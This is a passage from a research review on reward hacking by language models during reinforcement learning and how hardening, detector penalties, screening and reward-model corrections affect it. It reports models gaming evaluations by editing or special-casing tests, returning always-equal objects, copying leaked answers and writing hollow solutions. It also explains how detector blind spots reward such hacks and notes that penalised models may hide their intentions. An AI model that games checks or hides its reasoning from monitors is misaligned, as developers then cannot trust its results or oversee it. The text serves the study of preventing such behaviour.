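*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of hardening. Thaman gave 13 models tasks such as searching a large log, training a small prediction model and speeding up a program. The ordinary version of the environment followed common practice, with scoring scripts and leftover data within the agent's reach. Thaman then tested four hardening measures, separately and together.

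| Measure | What it does | Runs with an exploit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Randomised outputs | Changes file names or adds a unique code that must pass through each step | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | Checks that the agent did each required step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | Removes leftover data and restricts which folders the agent can read | 4.1% | 36.9% |
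| Hardened boundaries | Scores outside the sandbox, rejects malformed answers and protects the scoring files | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Task success was 83.2 percent without hardening and 82.8 percent with all four measures, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thaman recorded success and exploitation separately, so an agent that copied a correct answer counted under both. In one example, OpenAI's o3 found an index file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution took about eight. With the file removed, the same agent solved the task honestly.

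If many blocked agents had begun to fail, the success rate could have fallen by several points. Either most of them began solving the tasks without exploits, or their exploits had already been producing answers that failed the hidden check.

The benchmark's appendix breaks exploits down by category overall, but not after hardening, so it doesn't directly show whether any category rose. The most common categories overall were faking or skipping required steps (31 percent of exploits), using leaked information (24 percent) and tampering (19 percent). If those shares hold for the unhardened runs, each of the three appeared in at least 1.2 percent of those runs. In that case none of them can have risen, because all exploits together appeared in only 0.8 percent of runs after hardening.

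One of the three rarer categories could have. In the worst case, the measures eliminated every original exploit, and every remaining exploit was a substitute. The displacement ratio would then be 0.8/6.5, or about 0.12.

That limit covers only exploits that Thaman's rules could detect. Thaman also read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but finding none in 50 is consistent with exploits in up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs. This check could therefore have missed a new kind of exploit that replaced the blocked ones, even if it was as common as all the original exploits together.

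The four measures' separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but the combined reduction was 5.7. If agents switched to another exploit whenever one was blocked, each measure would achieve little alone, and the combined reduction would be larger than the sum. The result counts against heavy switching but does not rule it out, because the sum counts an exploit twice when two measures would each stop it.

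Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without changing which exploits were available. The median number of steps in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. Exploitation rose in all 13 models, and in o3 it went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. A measure that closes some exploits but makes honest work harder could therefore increase the use of the exploits that remain.

### Hidden, read-only and writable tests

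Restricting access to tests can have this drawback. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. They told the models to follow the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, based on real software repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent when they could edit the tests.

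The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, kept a record of earlier calls so that the same input could give two different outputs, and returned objects that counted as equal to anything. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 varied their methods more, with each of the four making up more than 14 percent of their cheats.

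Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access. In the read-only condition, they restored the original tests before scoring, so editing them didn't help. Models still performed well on the unaltered benchmark, and cheating fell most clearly for those that relied on editing, such as Opus 4.1. Models could still cheat by recognising particular tests or returning the all-equal objects. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, because a model cannot fit its code to a wrong answer it has never seen. But the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, since they could no longer use the tests to find what still needed fixing.

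The mix of cheating methods predicts how much cheating should remain under read-only access if models don't switch methods. Less than 21 percent of Opus 4.1's cheating used other methods, so its cheating rate should fall from 50 percent to at most about 10 percent. More than 42 percent of GPT-5's cheating did, so it should still cheat on at least 23 percent of tasks. A higher rate than these mixes predict would suggest displacement. Zhong and colleagues compare total cheating across the access levels, which does not show whether the surviving methods became more common or continued at the same rate.

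Displacement should be lower on ordinary tasks, which a blocked model could also solve honestly.

### When the policy can adapt

Both experiments tested models that had finished training. Such a model can try something else when an exploit fails, but it does not get better at the alternative from one run to the next. During training, an exploit that works in only 0.8 percent of rollouts gives the algorithm about 200 successful uses to reinforce in a step with 25,000 rollouts. A hacking rate that is low just after hardening may therefore rise as training continues.

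The Chinese company Xiaomi tried to find such exploits before training MiMo-V2.6. It removed build logs, old test results, leftover patches and later versions of each project, and blocked access to online fixes. A separate "hack agent", guided by examples from earlier training, searched the environments after each clean-up until it found no working exploit in any of them.

This is a demanding standard, but it depends on how well the hack agent searches. A policy that improves over thousands of rollouts may find something the hack agent missed, so the team kept auditing rollouts during training.

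*MiMo-V2.6* is the only training report discussed here that gives a hacking rate after the clean-up. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout the final run for both versions of the model. This low rate can't be attributed to hardening alone, because the team also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero and had earlier trained the model on examples of correcting its own cheating. Each step had about 25,000 rollouts, so a rate just under 2 percent would still mean nearly 500 hacks per step.

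The figure may also leave out other exploits, because the grader confirmed a hack when it found that a solution depended on an outside or leaked answer, the same class that the clean-up targeted. In separate audits, models trained without this grader increasingly used questionable methods to pass the tests. They hid errors, loosened input checks and changed settings just for the evaluation. These methods could be substitutes for copying published fixes, but the report gives no counts, and the comparison tested the effect of removing the grader, not of hardening the environment.

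The Maco-RL developers also removed the leaks they had identified, and isolated and restored the test files. They did not report how often the model hacked afterwards. This omission matters because the coding tasks were hard, and a policy that rarely earns reward by solving tasks can increase its reward the most by exploiting any remaining leak. When the developers screened new tasks of this type, a model failed all eight attempts on 82 percent of them.

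*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), an earlier report from the MiMo team, describes a similar leak. The team trained another model in uncleaned environments and counted commands in its rollouts that suggested hacking. The counts showed that the model tended to look up later versions of the code. The team says that after cleaning its environments, it repeatedly confirmed that its own model did not hack, but it doesn't report a hacking rate.

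Another approach is to close the loophole throughout training and reopen it afterwards. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent whose environment intercepted attempts to retrieve published fixes and returned a warning. When the researchers later let the agent use commands that read a project's history, its performance fell slightly. They suggest that the agent had never learned to cheat with those commands, so its attempts to cheat worked less well than ordinary problem-solving.

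Closing loopholes early and continuously may stop a policy from learning to exploit them, whereas a block added late may leave that skill in place. However, a small change in the overall score does not show how often the agent cheated, since worse results on some tasks could have offset gains from copied repairs on others.

*MiMo-V2.6* and *Maco-RL* show that developers found and closed many leaks. Neither paper compares total hacking in matched training runs with and without hardening, so neither provides a displacement ratio.

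### Partial repairs that did not hold

*Maco-RL* also describes a failure that returned after two incomplete repairs. On office tasks, a language model that helped score the agent's work was too lenient about badly formatted commands. In one rollout, the system rejected 90 commands over 144 turns, yet the agent received full reward. Two training steps later, every rollout of this type contained rejected commands.

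The developers went back to an earlier copy of the model and deducted 0.1 from the reward for each formatting error, but the problem returned about 75 steps later. They went back again and shortened the rollouts, and the reward collapsed again. Finally, they ended each rollout at the first malformed command and gave it no reward, and training remained stable for the next 100 steps. This was not displacement, because the same failure came back each time. However, a developer who stopped watching before the problem returned would have thought the first fix had worked.

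### Patching one loophole after another

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated patching most directly, using rules written for people. Its SocioHack collection contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations, minus the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model proposed plans for scoring well under the rules, without being asked to look for loopholes, and a second model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system patched the rules to ban that strategy, and any later plan that broke a patch earned no reward.

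With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61 percent of the removed amendments. An untrained copy that saw its own growing list of patches found 43 percent with the same number of attempts. Another untrained copy, which produced many plans without seeing any patches, found 54 percent. Seeing patches therefore did not make an untrained model search more widely, but a model that could learn kept finding new loopholes as the old ones closed.

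The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds for five of the real rule systems.

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The model was still finding loopholes late in training, but its best scores mostly came early, and later substitutes were generally worth less than the exploits they replaced. The number of distinct loopholes does not measure total exploitation, and these figures cannot give a displacement ratio without an unpatched run for comparison. The results are consistent with patches reducing the reward from exploitation without ending it.

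Liu and colleagues found that many patches were shallow. They banned the visible wording of a strategy but left the mechanism that made it profitable, so the model could comply with the patch and continue much as before. In the drug-patent rules, for example, a manufacturer profits from delaying cheaper copies of its drug, and each patch closed one method of delay but left delay itself profitable. The model's first patch limited repeated automatic delays during lawsuits, which US law had restricted in 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, and then the practice of moving patients to a slightly altered drug.

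SocioHack probably makes displacement look more likely than it would be in ordinary training. The system gave more reward to plans that beat the previous best score, and it wrote the patches automatically, while a person who understood the mechanism might have written broader ones. The results also depend on language models that simulated outcomes and matched loopholes to amendments, although the matching model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

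### How many loopholes remain

Hardening matters less if the tasks contain many loopholes that no one has closed. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told models to find ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round on the most promising candidates, they confirmed that 331 tasks, or 18 percent, were hackable.

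The figure measures how many tasks can be hacked, not how often models cheat when nobody asks them to. It could be too low, because a task counted as hackable only if the three models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, exploited it. More capable models might find loopholes in some of the other 1,529 tasks.

Restricting access would close only some of the loopholes. Of the 3,632 successful hacks, 529 involved reading the scoring code or an answer key, and 428 replaced or altered system programs. Hiding those files and scoring outside the sandbox should stop many of these. But 2,243 hacks, or 62 percent, included a hollow solution, which passed the tests but contained no real logic. An agent may be able to write one without using a forbidden file, because the weakness is in what the tests check.

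When a solution passes the tests without properly doing the task, the tests need to be improved. The MiMo-V2.6 team looked for weak tests by having an agent attempt each coding task four times while another agent judged the results against the written task. A solution that passed but looked wrong suggested that the tests were incomplete. This work is slow because exploits can be specific to individual tasks, as the ones Bercovich and colleagues found were. A stronger test therefore usually protects only the task it belongs to, whereas moving the scoring code can protect every task at once.

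## Penalising the exploits that are detected

Some exploits, such as passing weak tests without solving the task, are hard to prevent by changing the environment. A developer can instead leave the exploit possible and remove the reward for using it. This requires a detector, which misses some hacks and flags some honest work.

### How penalties and screening change training

To apply a penalty, the training program computes the proxy reward, runs the detector, and subtracts a set amount if the rollout is flagged. The algorithm then compares the reduced reward with those of other rollouts on the same task. Screening instead removes flagged rollouts before that comparison, so they neither count towards the average reward nor change the policy.

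Suppose 16 rollouts of one repair task include 4 hacks, 2 real repairs and 10 honest failures, and passing the tests earns a reward of 1. GRPO reinforces rollouts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. The table shows each reward minus the average, before GRPO scales the difference, for a detector that makes no mistakes.

| Treatment of hacks | Hack | Repair | Honest failure |
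|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.13 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| Penalty of 2 | −0.88 | +1.13 | +0.13 |
| Screening | No update | +0.83 | −0.17 |

A penalty of 1 only cancels the reward, so a hack scores the same as an honest failure, while a penalty of 2 makes it score lower. Under screening, training never discourages the hack directly, and hacking becomes rarer only if other behaviour becomes more common.

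Penalising the hacks that are detected can raise the score of one that is missed. If the detector catches three of the four hacks and the penalty is 2, the group's average falls to 0 and the missed hack scores +1, compared with +0.63 without penalties. If the missed hack used a different exploit from the other three, training now reinforces that exploit more strongly. False alarms discourage real repairs.

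### When a hack still pays

If the agent cannot solve a task and the detector raises no false alarms, a hack stays profitable as long as the detection rate times the penalty is less than the reward gained. To allow for honest successes and false alarms, let $G$ be the extra reward for passing the tests and $P$ the penalty. Let $s$ be the share of honest attempts that succeed, $d$ the share of hacks that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags. A hack earns $G-dP$ on average and an honest attempt earns $sG-fP$, so hacking pays better when

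$$(1-s)\,G>(d-f)\,P$$

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the usual penalty for a flagged solution was 3 points. With a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points. Honest attempts that succeed 35 percent of the time average about 1.25 points after penalties for false alarms.

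Honest work therefore earns more reward on average, but not on every problem. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 points, while the hack still earns four times as much. With these rewards, hacking earns more on any problem that the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. The formula also gives the smallest penalty that removes hacking's advantage.

| Detector accuracy | Smallest penalty if the model solves 35% | Smallest penalty if it solves none |
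|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| 50% | None is large enough | None is large enough |

A detector that flags hacks and honest work equally often cannot make hacking less attractive, however large the penalty, because honest attempts lose as much reward on average as hacks do.

Easier problems reduce the gain from hacking, the left side of the formula. Wong and colleagues compared a training set on which the model initially solved 20 percent of problems with an easier one on which it solved 49 percent. Without a detector, all ten runs on the harder set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easier runs barely changed the result, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delaying it.

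### Penalties with a reliable detector

The Countdown-Code puzzles nearly remove the detection problem. Every hack alters a file, so a program can find it by comparing the files with the originals.

*Countdown-Code* first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the answers that passed the test, including the 1.2 percent that cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked more than 96 percent of the puzzles. The paper then repeated that model's training with a penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. A correct solution earned 1, a hack earned $1-p$, and a failure earned 0.

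All three penalties brought hacking below 20 percent, and larger ones worked better. The share of puzzles actually solved (the true reward) recovered and kept rising during training. Removing the cheating examples before the fine-tuning worked better still, with hacking staying near zero and the model solving about 78 percent of the puzzles.

Even the largest penalty left a hack with a reward of 0.25, more than a failure earns. The penalties could still work because GRPO compares rollouts of the same puzzle. Suppose seven of eight rollouts hack and each earns 0.75 after a penalty of 0.25. If the eighth solves the puzzle, the average reward is 0.78, so training reinforces only the solution. If the eighth fails, the average is 0.66 and training reinforces the hacks. These penalties should therefore leave some hacking on puzzles that the model cannot solve.

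The researchers also tested the trained models on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. They counted hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Without a penalty in puzzle training, this share was 0.38 on HumanEval and 0.14 on LeetCodeDataset. As the penalty increased, the shares fell to 0.15 and 0.03.

The exploit that became rarer on HumanEval was different from the one penalised on the puzzles. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by replacing the test, whereas on HumanEval it hardcoded answers to the visible tests, which the penalty never covered. The fall in hacking on HumanEval is therefore a diffusion of benefits, and the fall on LeetCodeDataset probably is too, since the researchers used the same definition of a hack there.

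This diffusion is limited. Before any of this training, the model's hardcoding rate on HumanEval was 0.03. Training on the puzzles without a penalty raised it to 0.38, and the penalty prevented much of that increase. The experiment does not show that a penalty can remove a hardcoding habit a model already had.

The measure could exaggerate the change, because the share also falls if a model passes more tests honestly. But for that to explain the whole drop, passing solutions would have had to become 2.5 times as common on HumanEval and nearly 5 times as common on LeetCodeDataset. Another model labelled the hacks, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. It looked for hardcoding, so it might have missed a different kind of hack that replaced hardcoding.

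Ward and colleagues' penalty on the same puzzles did little to reduce hardcoding elsewhere, perhaps because it covered only replaced tests and let the model keep practising another exploit. A penalty on every altered file, by contrast, left honest work as the only way to earn full reward. The two experiments used different models and starting points, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

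### Penalties and screening with less reliable detectors

Most training tasks have no simple file comparison that reveals every hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the researchers who trained Qwen3-4B, compared penalties and screening using detectors of varying quality. The model could cheat by supplying its own version of the function that tested its code. Before training, it did so or tried to in only 0.09 percent of answers. After training with no intervention, it hacked 79 percent of test problems, and in another 14 percent it solved the problem but still replaced the function.

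The researchers ran each arrangement with three different random seeds. With perfect labels, a penalty kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9 percent. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained in an environment without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

They then reversed some of the labels at random. With 90 percent accurate labels, one of the three penalty runs ended in hacking, and the hacking rate averaged 15 percent. The researchers found that a few missed hacks had raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all rollouts, so training reinforced hacking even though most hacks were penalised.

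They also tried two realistic detectors. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, was about 80 percent accurate during training. It prevented hacking in all three runs that used it for penalties, but one of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. A language-model judge caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of hacks but raised so many false alarms that it was only about 50 percent accurate. Two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking.

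Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and only one penalty run. But at the same detector accuracy, screened models learned to solve about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones, probably because a false alarm under screening wastes a good rollout without teaching the model to avoid it.

Screening out too many rollouts can also lead to hacking. In one run, the detector removed more than half of the rollouts, which left few for the model to learn from. The hacks it missed then had a large influence on each update, and hacking took over within a few steps.

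Three runs are too few to estimate how often an arrangement fails, because one failure in three is consistent with a true failure rate from about 1 to 91 percent. The results also do not follow the calculation closely. It predicts more hacking with labels that are 70 percent accurate than with labels that are 90 percent accurate, yet the only penalty run in which hacking rose above 20 percent used the more accurate labels.

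*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a conference version of the benchmark, added a medical-advice environment that partly rewarded sycophancy. It also reports that results varied between runs. The larger 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and twice as many training steps, and hacking emerged in four of the ten runs that used screening with perfect labels. If 40 percent of such runs fail, three runs would all succeed about 22 percent of the time, so the earlier result could easily have been luck.

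Hacking could break out despite perfect labels because the researchers counted a rollout as a hack only if the model replaced the testing function and its solution was wrong. If the solution was right, the rollout stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model still learned to replace the function. Once it did this routinely, it also did so when its solution was wrong, and those rollouts were hacks.

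### When a detector's mistakes follow a pattern

The calculation assumes that every hack is equally likely to escape detection, but a real detector often misses particular kinds. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of hacks, and the rewards are the same as in the Qwen3-4B experiments. If its misses are random, every exploit earns 0.8 points on average. If it always catches exploit A and never catches exploit B, and B makes up a tenth of hacks, A earns 0.5 points and B earns 3.5. The detection rate is the same, but the rewards now create a strong incentive to replace A with B.

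Wong and colleagues found that random mistakes did less harm than the mistakes of real detectors. Simulated detectors that were 70 or 90 percent accurate and erred at random prevented hacking at least as well as real probes and judges with the same or higher measured accuracy. Most runs with the basic versions of the real detectors still ended in hacking. Two language-model judges each caught 67 percent of hacks in a test before training, but models trained with one solved 19.4 percent of problems and models trained with the other solved 12.7 percent.

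A larger penalty cannot fully make up for such gaps. In these experiments, small penalties did little to suppress hacking. Larger ones suppressed it more, but they also made false alarms more harmful. The researchers tried a penalty proportional to the detector's score, which took some reward from nearly every rollout. When they set its maximum at twice the reward for a correct solution, 40 percent of runs collapsed, and the models gave empty or trivial answers that avoided the penalty. A developer who counted only hacks would have mistaken these runs for successes. Collapse was rare overall, affecting 12 of the study's 670 training runs.

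Penalising a model's visible reasoning carries a further risk, because the model may learn to hide its intentions while it continues to hack.

In two other environments, the researchers made the detectors quicker to flag an answer, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or switched the probe from penalties to screening. In the medical environment, the improved judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, with no loss of accuracy.

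The other environment gave too much reward for detail in short biographies, and models learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 percent of the inventions in its test data but caught about 30 percent of those that emerged during training. Developers should therefore test a detector on hacks from the current run as well as on examples collected beforehand.

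None of the Qwen3-4B experiments gives a displacement ratio. Each environment had one main loophole, and the researchers recorded its overall hacking rate but did not count each way of exploiting it before and after a penalty. A model could therefore have switched from a variant the detector caught to one it missed, and the switch would not be visible in the overall rate.

### Training a detector against a hacker

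A developer can look for a detector's blind spots before using it. In adversarial reward auditing, a method from Beigi and colleagues, two models called the hacker and the auditor are trained against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The hacker earns reward for answers that the reward model scores highly and the auditor rates as genuine. The auditor learns to use the reward model's internal activations to tell the hacker's exploits from good answers.

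Not every high-scoring answer from the hacker is an exploit, so the researchers chose examples for the auditor that scored higher than the answer people had preferred and differed from the rejected answer in an unusual way. They also stored exploits that the auditor had missed and kept training it on them. Otherwise, the auditor could learn to catch the hacker's latest exploit but forget an earlier one, which would then work again.

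After this contest, the researchers freeze the auditor and use it to train an ordinary model. They do not subtract a fixed penalty. They multiply the reward by a power of the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine:

$$\text{adjusted reward}=\text{reward}\times(\text{probability genuine})^{\gamma}$$

In a test of 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the genuine answers had an average rating of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 percent. A larger $\gamma$ suppresses more hacking, but beyond a certain point it also takes too much reward from good answers.

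The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models they tested, were as follows.

| | Before reinforcement learning | No defence | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The model remained useful with the auditor. It solved 38.4 percent of the coding problems, compared with 37.1 percent with no defence, and its helpfulness score fell only from 79.2 to 78.6.

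The "retrained reward model" column gives the results of using the hacker's answers to correct the reward model instead. Beigi and colleagues argue that this did less well because it is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor judges every answer during training. But the retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the auditor is also frozen during that training. The auditor's advantage more likely comes from how it learned to recognise exploits.

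A single auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit did almost as well as three specialised ones, so a model that switched from flattery to long answers would still face the same auditor. Gaming of code tests still stayed well above its starting level, and the researchers do not break down the remaining hacks by type. These could be the original exploits at a lower rate, or substitutes that neither the hacker nor the auditor had found. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activations, and may miss an exploit that resembles the answers people prefer.

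## Correcting one bias in a reward model

Adversarial auditing lowers the reward for suspicious answers without changing the reward model. A developer can also correct the reward model itself, for example so that it stops giving extra reward for length. Answers that exploit its other biases still earn extra reward, and a policy may come to rely on those biases more.

### Where the biases come from

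A reward model learns from pairs of answers and a record of which one a person preferred. In the standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, a person prefers answer 2 to answer 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, but the record leaves out people's reasons. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, mostly because it covers more of the question. A model that gives the longer answer 0.4 more points predicts the same 60 percent, and length is easier to detect than completeness. A policy can then earn those points by padding.

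Flattery and neat formatting can affect the scores in the same way. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they remain after training compresses many human standards into one number.

A common correction estimates how many points each feature contributes to an answer's score, then subtracts one feature's contribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the contributions of the other measured features stay exactly the same on the answers used for the estimate. The corrected model still rewards flattery, much as a patched proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still omits other attributes.

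### Whether the other biases grow

Correcting another bias will not necessarily make a policy flatter more, even if flattery still earns reward, because a single answer can be long, flattering and full of lists. In the earlier KL example, blocking one exploit increased the others' share of rollouts because each rollout used at most one exploit.

A simple case from Lamparth and colleagues shows what happens instead. Suppose the length and confidence of the reference policy's answers follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$, and measure both in standard deviations. The reward model gives $a$ points per unit of length and $b$ per unit of confidence. The best policy under a KL penalty then raises average length by $(a+\rho b)/\beta$ and average confidence by $(b+\rho a)/\beta$. Correcting the length bias sets $a$ to zero, so length falls by $a/\beta$ and confidence changes by $-\rho a/\beta$.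 Dividing the second change by the fall in length gives

$$\text{displacement ratio}=-\rho$$

If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, each unit of length removed adds 0.3 units of confidence. If longer answers tend to be more confident, the correction reduces both length and confidence, which is a diffusion of benefits. The change in confidence per unit of length removed does not depend on $b$, the reward for confidence. Even if the reward model does not reward confidence, it can rise because answers have become shorter.

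This result assumes that $\beta$ stays fixed. A developer might instead train until the policy has moved a set KL distance from the reference policy. With three uncorrelated and equally rewarded features, correcting one would then increase the policy's shift on each of the other two by 22 percent.

### Two shortcuts in an image classifier

The clearest test of substitution comes from image classification. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier must label a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each picture also contains a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each of these cues matches the car's type 95 percent of the time, so a classifier can do well while paying little attention to the car. In the test set, each cue matches only half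 the time.

The researchers measured how much accuracy dropped when one or both cues were misleading. They then tried methods that use labels for a cue to reduce the classifier's reliance on it. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups of images that the classifier handles worst, and SUBG discards images until the groups are the same size. The table shows the drop in percentage points, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

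| Method | Labelled cue | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| SUBG | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

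Li and colleagues tested four such methods with labels for one cue at a time. In all eight combinations of method and cue, the drop for the unlabelled cue was 1.2 to 3.9 times as large as under ordinary training, but the drop when both cues were misleading was smaller. Labels for both cues reduced all three drops. However, the training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, so only about 20 contain two misleading cues. With both labels, SUBG had to discard nearly all the other images, and its accuracy on images like those in training fell from 97.6 to 71.1 percent.

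The evidence from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is weaker. Li and colleagues discovered that classifiers use a watermark as a sign that a picture shows a carton. Altering the textures of training images made a classifier rely less on texture, but a watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. Training on images with added watermarks reduced the watermark's effect to 14 points and barely changed reliance on texture or background.

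A larger drop in accuracy when one cue misleads doesn't have to mean that the classifier relies on that cue more. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a model that adds up the cues. Suppose the car contributes 2 points towards the right answer, the background 3 and the object 4, and a misleading cue subtracts its points instead. If only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 and the classifier is right. If it is then trained to ignore the background, the total is 2 − 4 = −2 and it is wrong, although the object counts for as much as before. When the background and object both mislead, the same training improves the total from −5 to −2.

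Alavi found the same pattern in a neural network trained on photographs of birds, with the background and a watermark as cues. Teaching the network to ignore the background raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but reduced it from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading. In a test with eight artificial cues, teaching a network to ignore four reduced accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

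### From a classifier to a policy

A classifier doesn't control which images it receives, but a policy writes the answers that the reward model scores, so its answers can contain far more of a rewarded feature than those in the preference data. Training can also easily find such features, because ordinary answers already vary in length, tone and layout.

The reward model resembles the classifier more closely, since it scores answers it didn't produce. Substitution could therefore happen at two stages. Retraining the reward model on data that hides one shortcut could make it rely on another, and even if it doesn't, the policy could shift towards a bias the reward model already had.

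Lamparth and colleagues tested the policy directly by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with an unchanged reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change.

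Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the levels they had before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the changes as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, and the penalty reduced the reward for each extra word. Under the formula above, confidence can rise even if it isn't rewarded. To separate the explanations, a researcher could repeat the experiment with a reward model that does not reward confidence.

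Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. By the simple formula, a length penalty should therefore increase sycophancy, but the experiment detected no increase. The link between shorter answers and sycophancy may be too weak to matter, or it may not hold for this model and this measure of sycophancy.

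### Corrections for length and format

Researchers first tried to correct reward models' bias toward longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists the main approaches. One from 2023 used a "product of experts" to separate what people wanted from how long the answer was. Later work balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, or subtracted points for length. ODIN, from 2024, trained separate scores for quality and length, then discarded the length score before training the policy. These methods often reduced length bias, but most addressed only one bias.

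Few researchers who corrected one bias checked what happened to the others. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for reward models and related methods, and no study reported enough about untargeted biases to establish that the correction had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. True quality fell in at least one setting under five of the corrections, and for two of those the fall appeared when the reviewers re-tested them. Another twelve improved the policy, but their developers did not track a stated set of other biases. None of the studies measured the trained policy's confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment.

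Even the targeted bias can remain after a correction that appears to work. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Zeyu Huang and co-authors that removes the overall relationship between score and length. On one set of prompts, the average correlation strength across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias.

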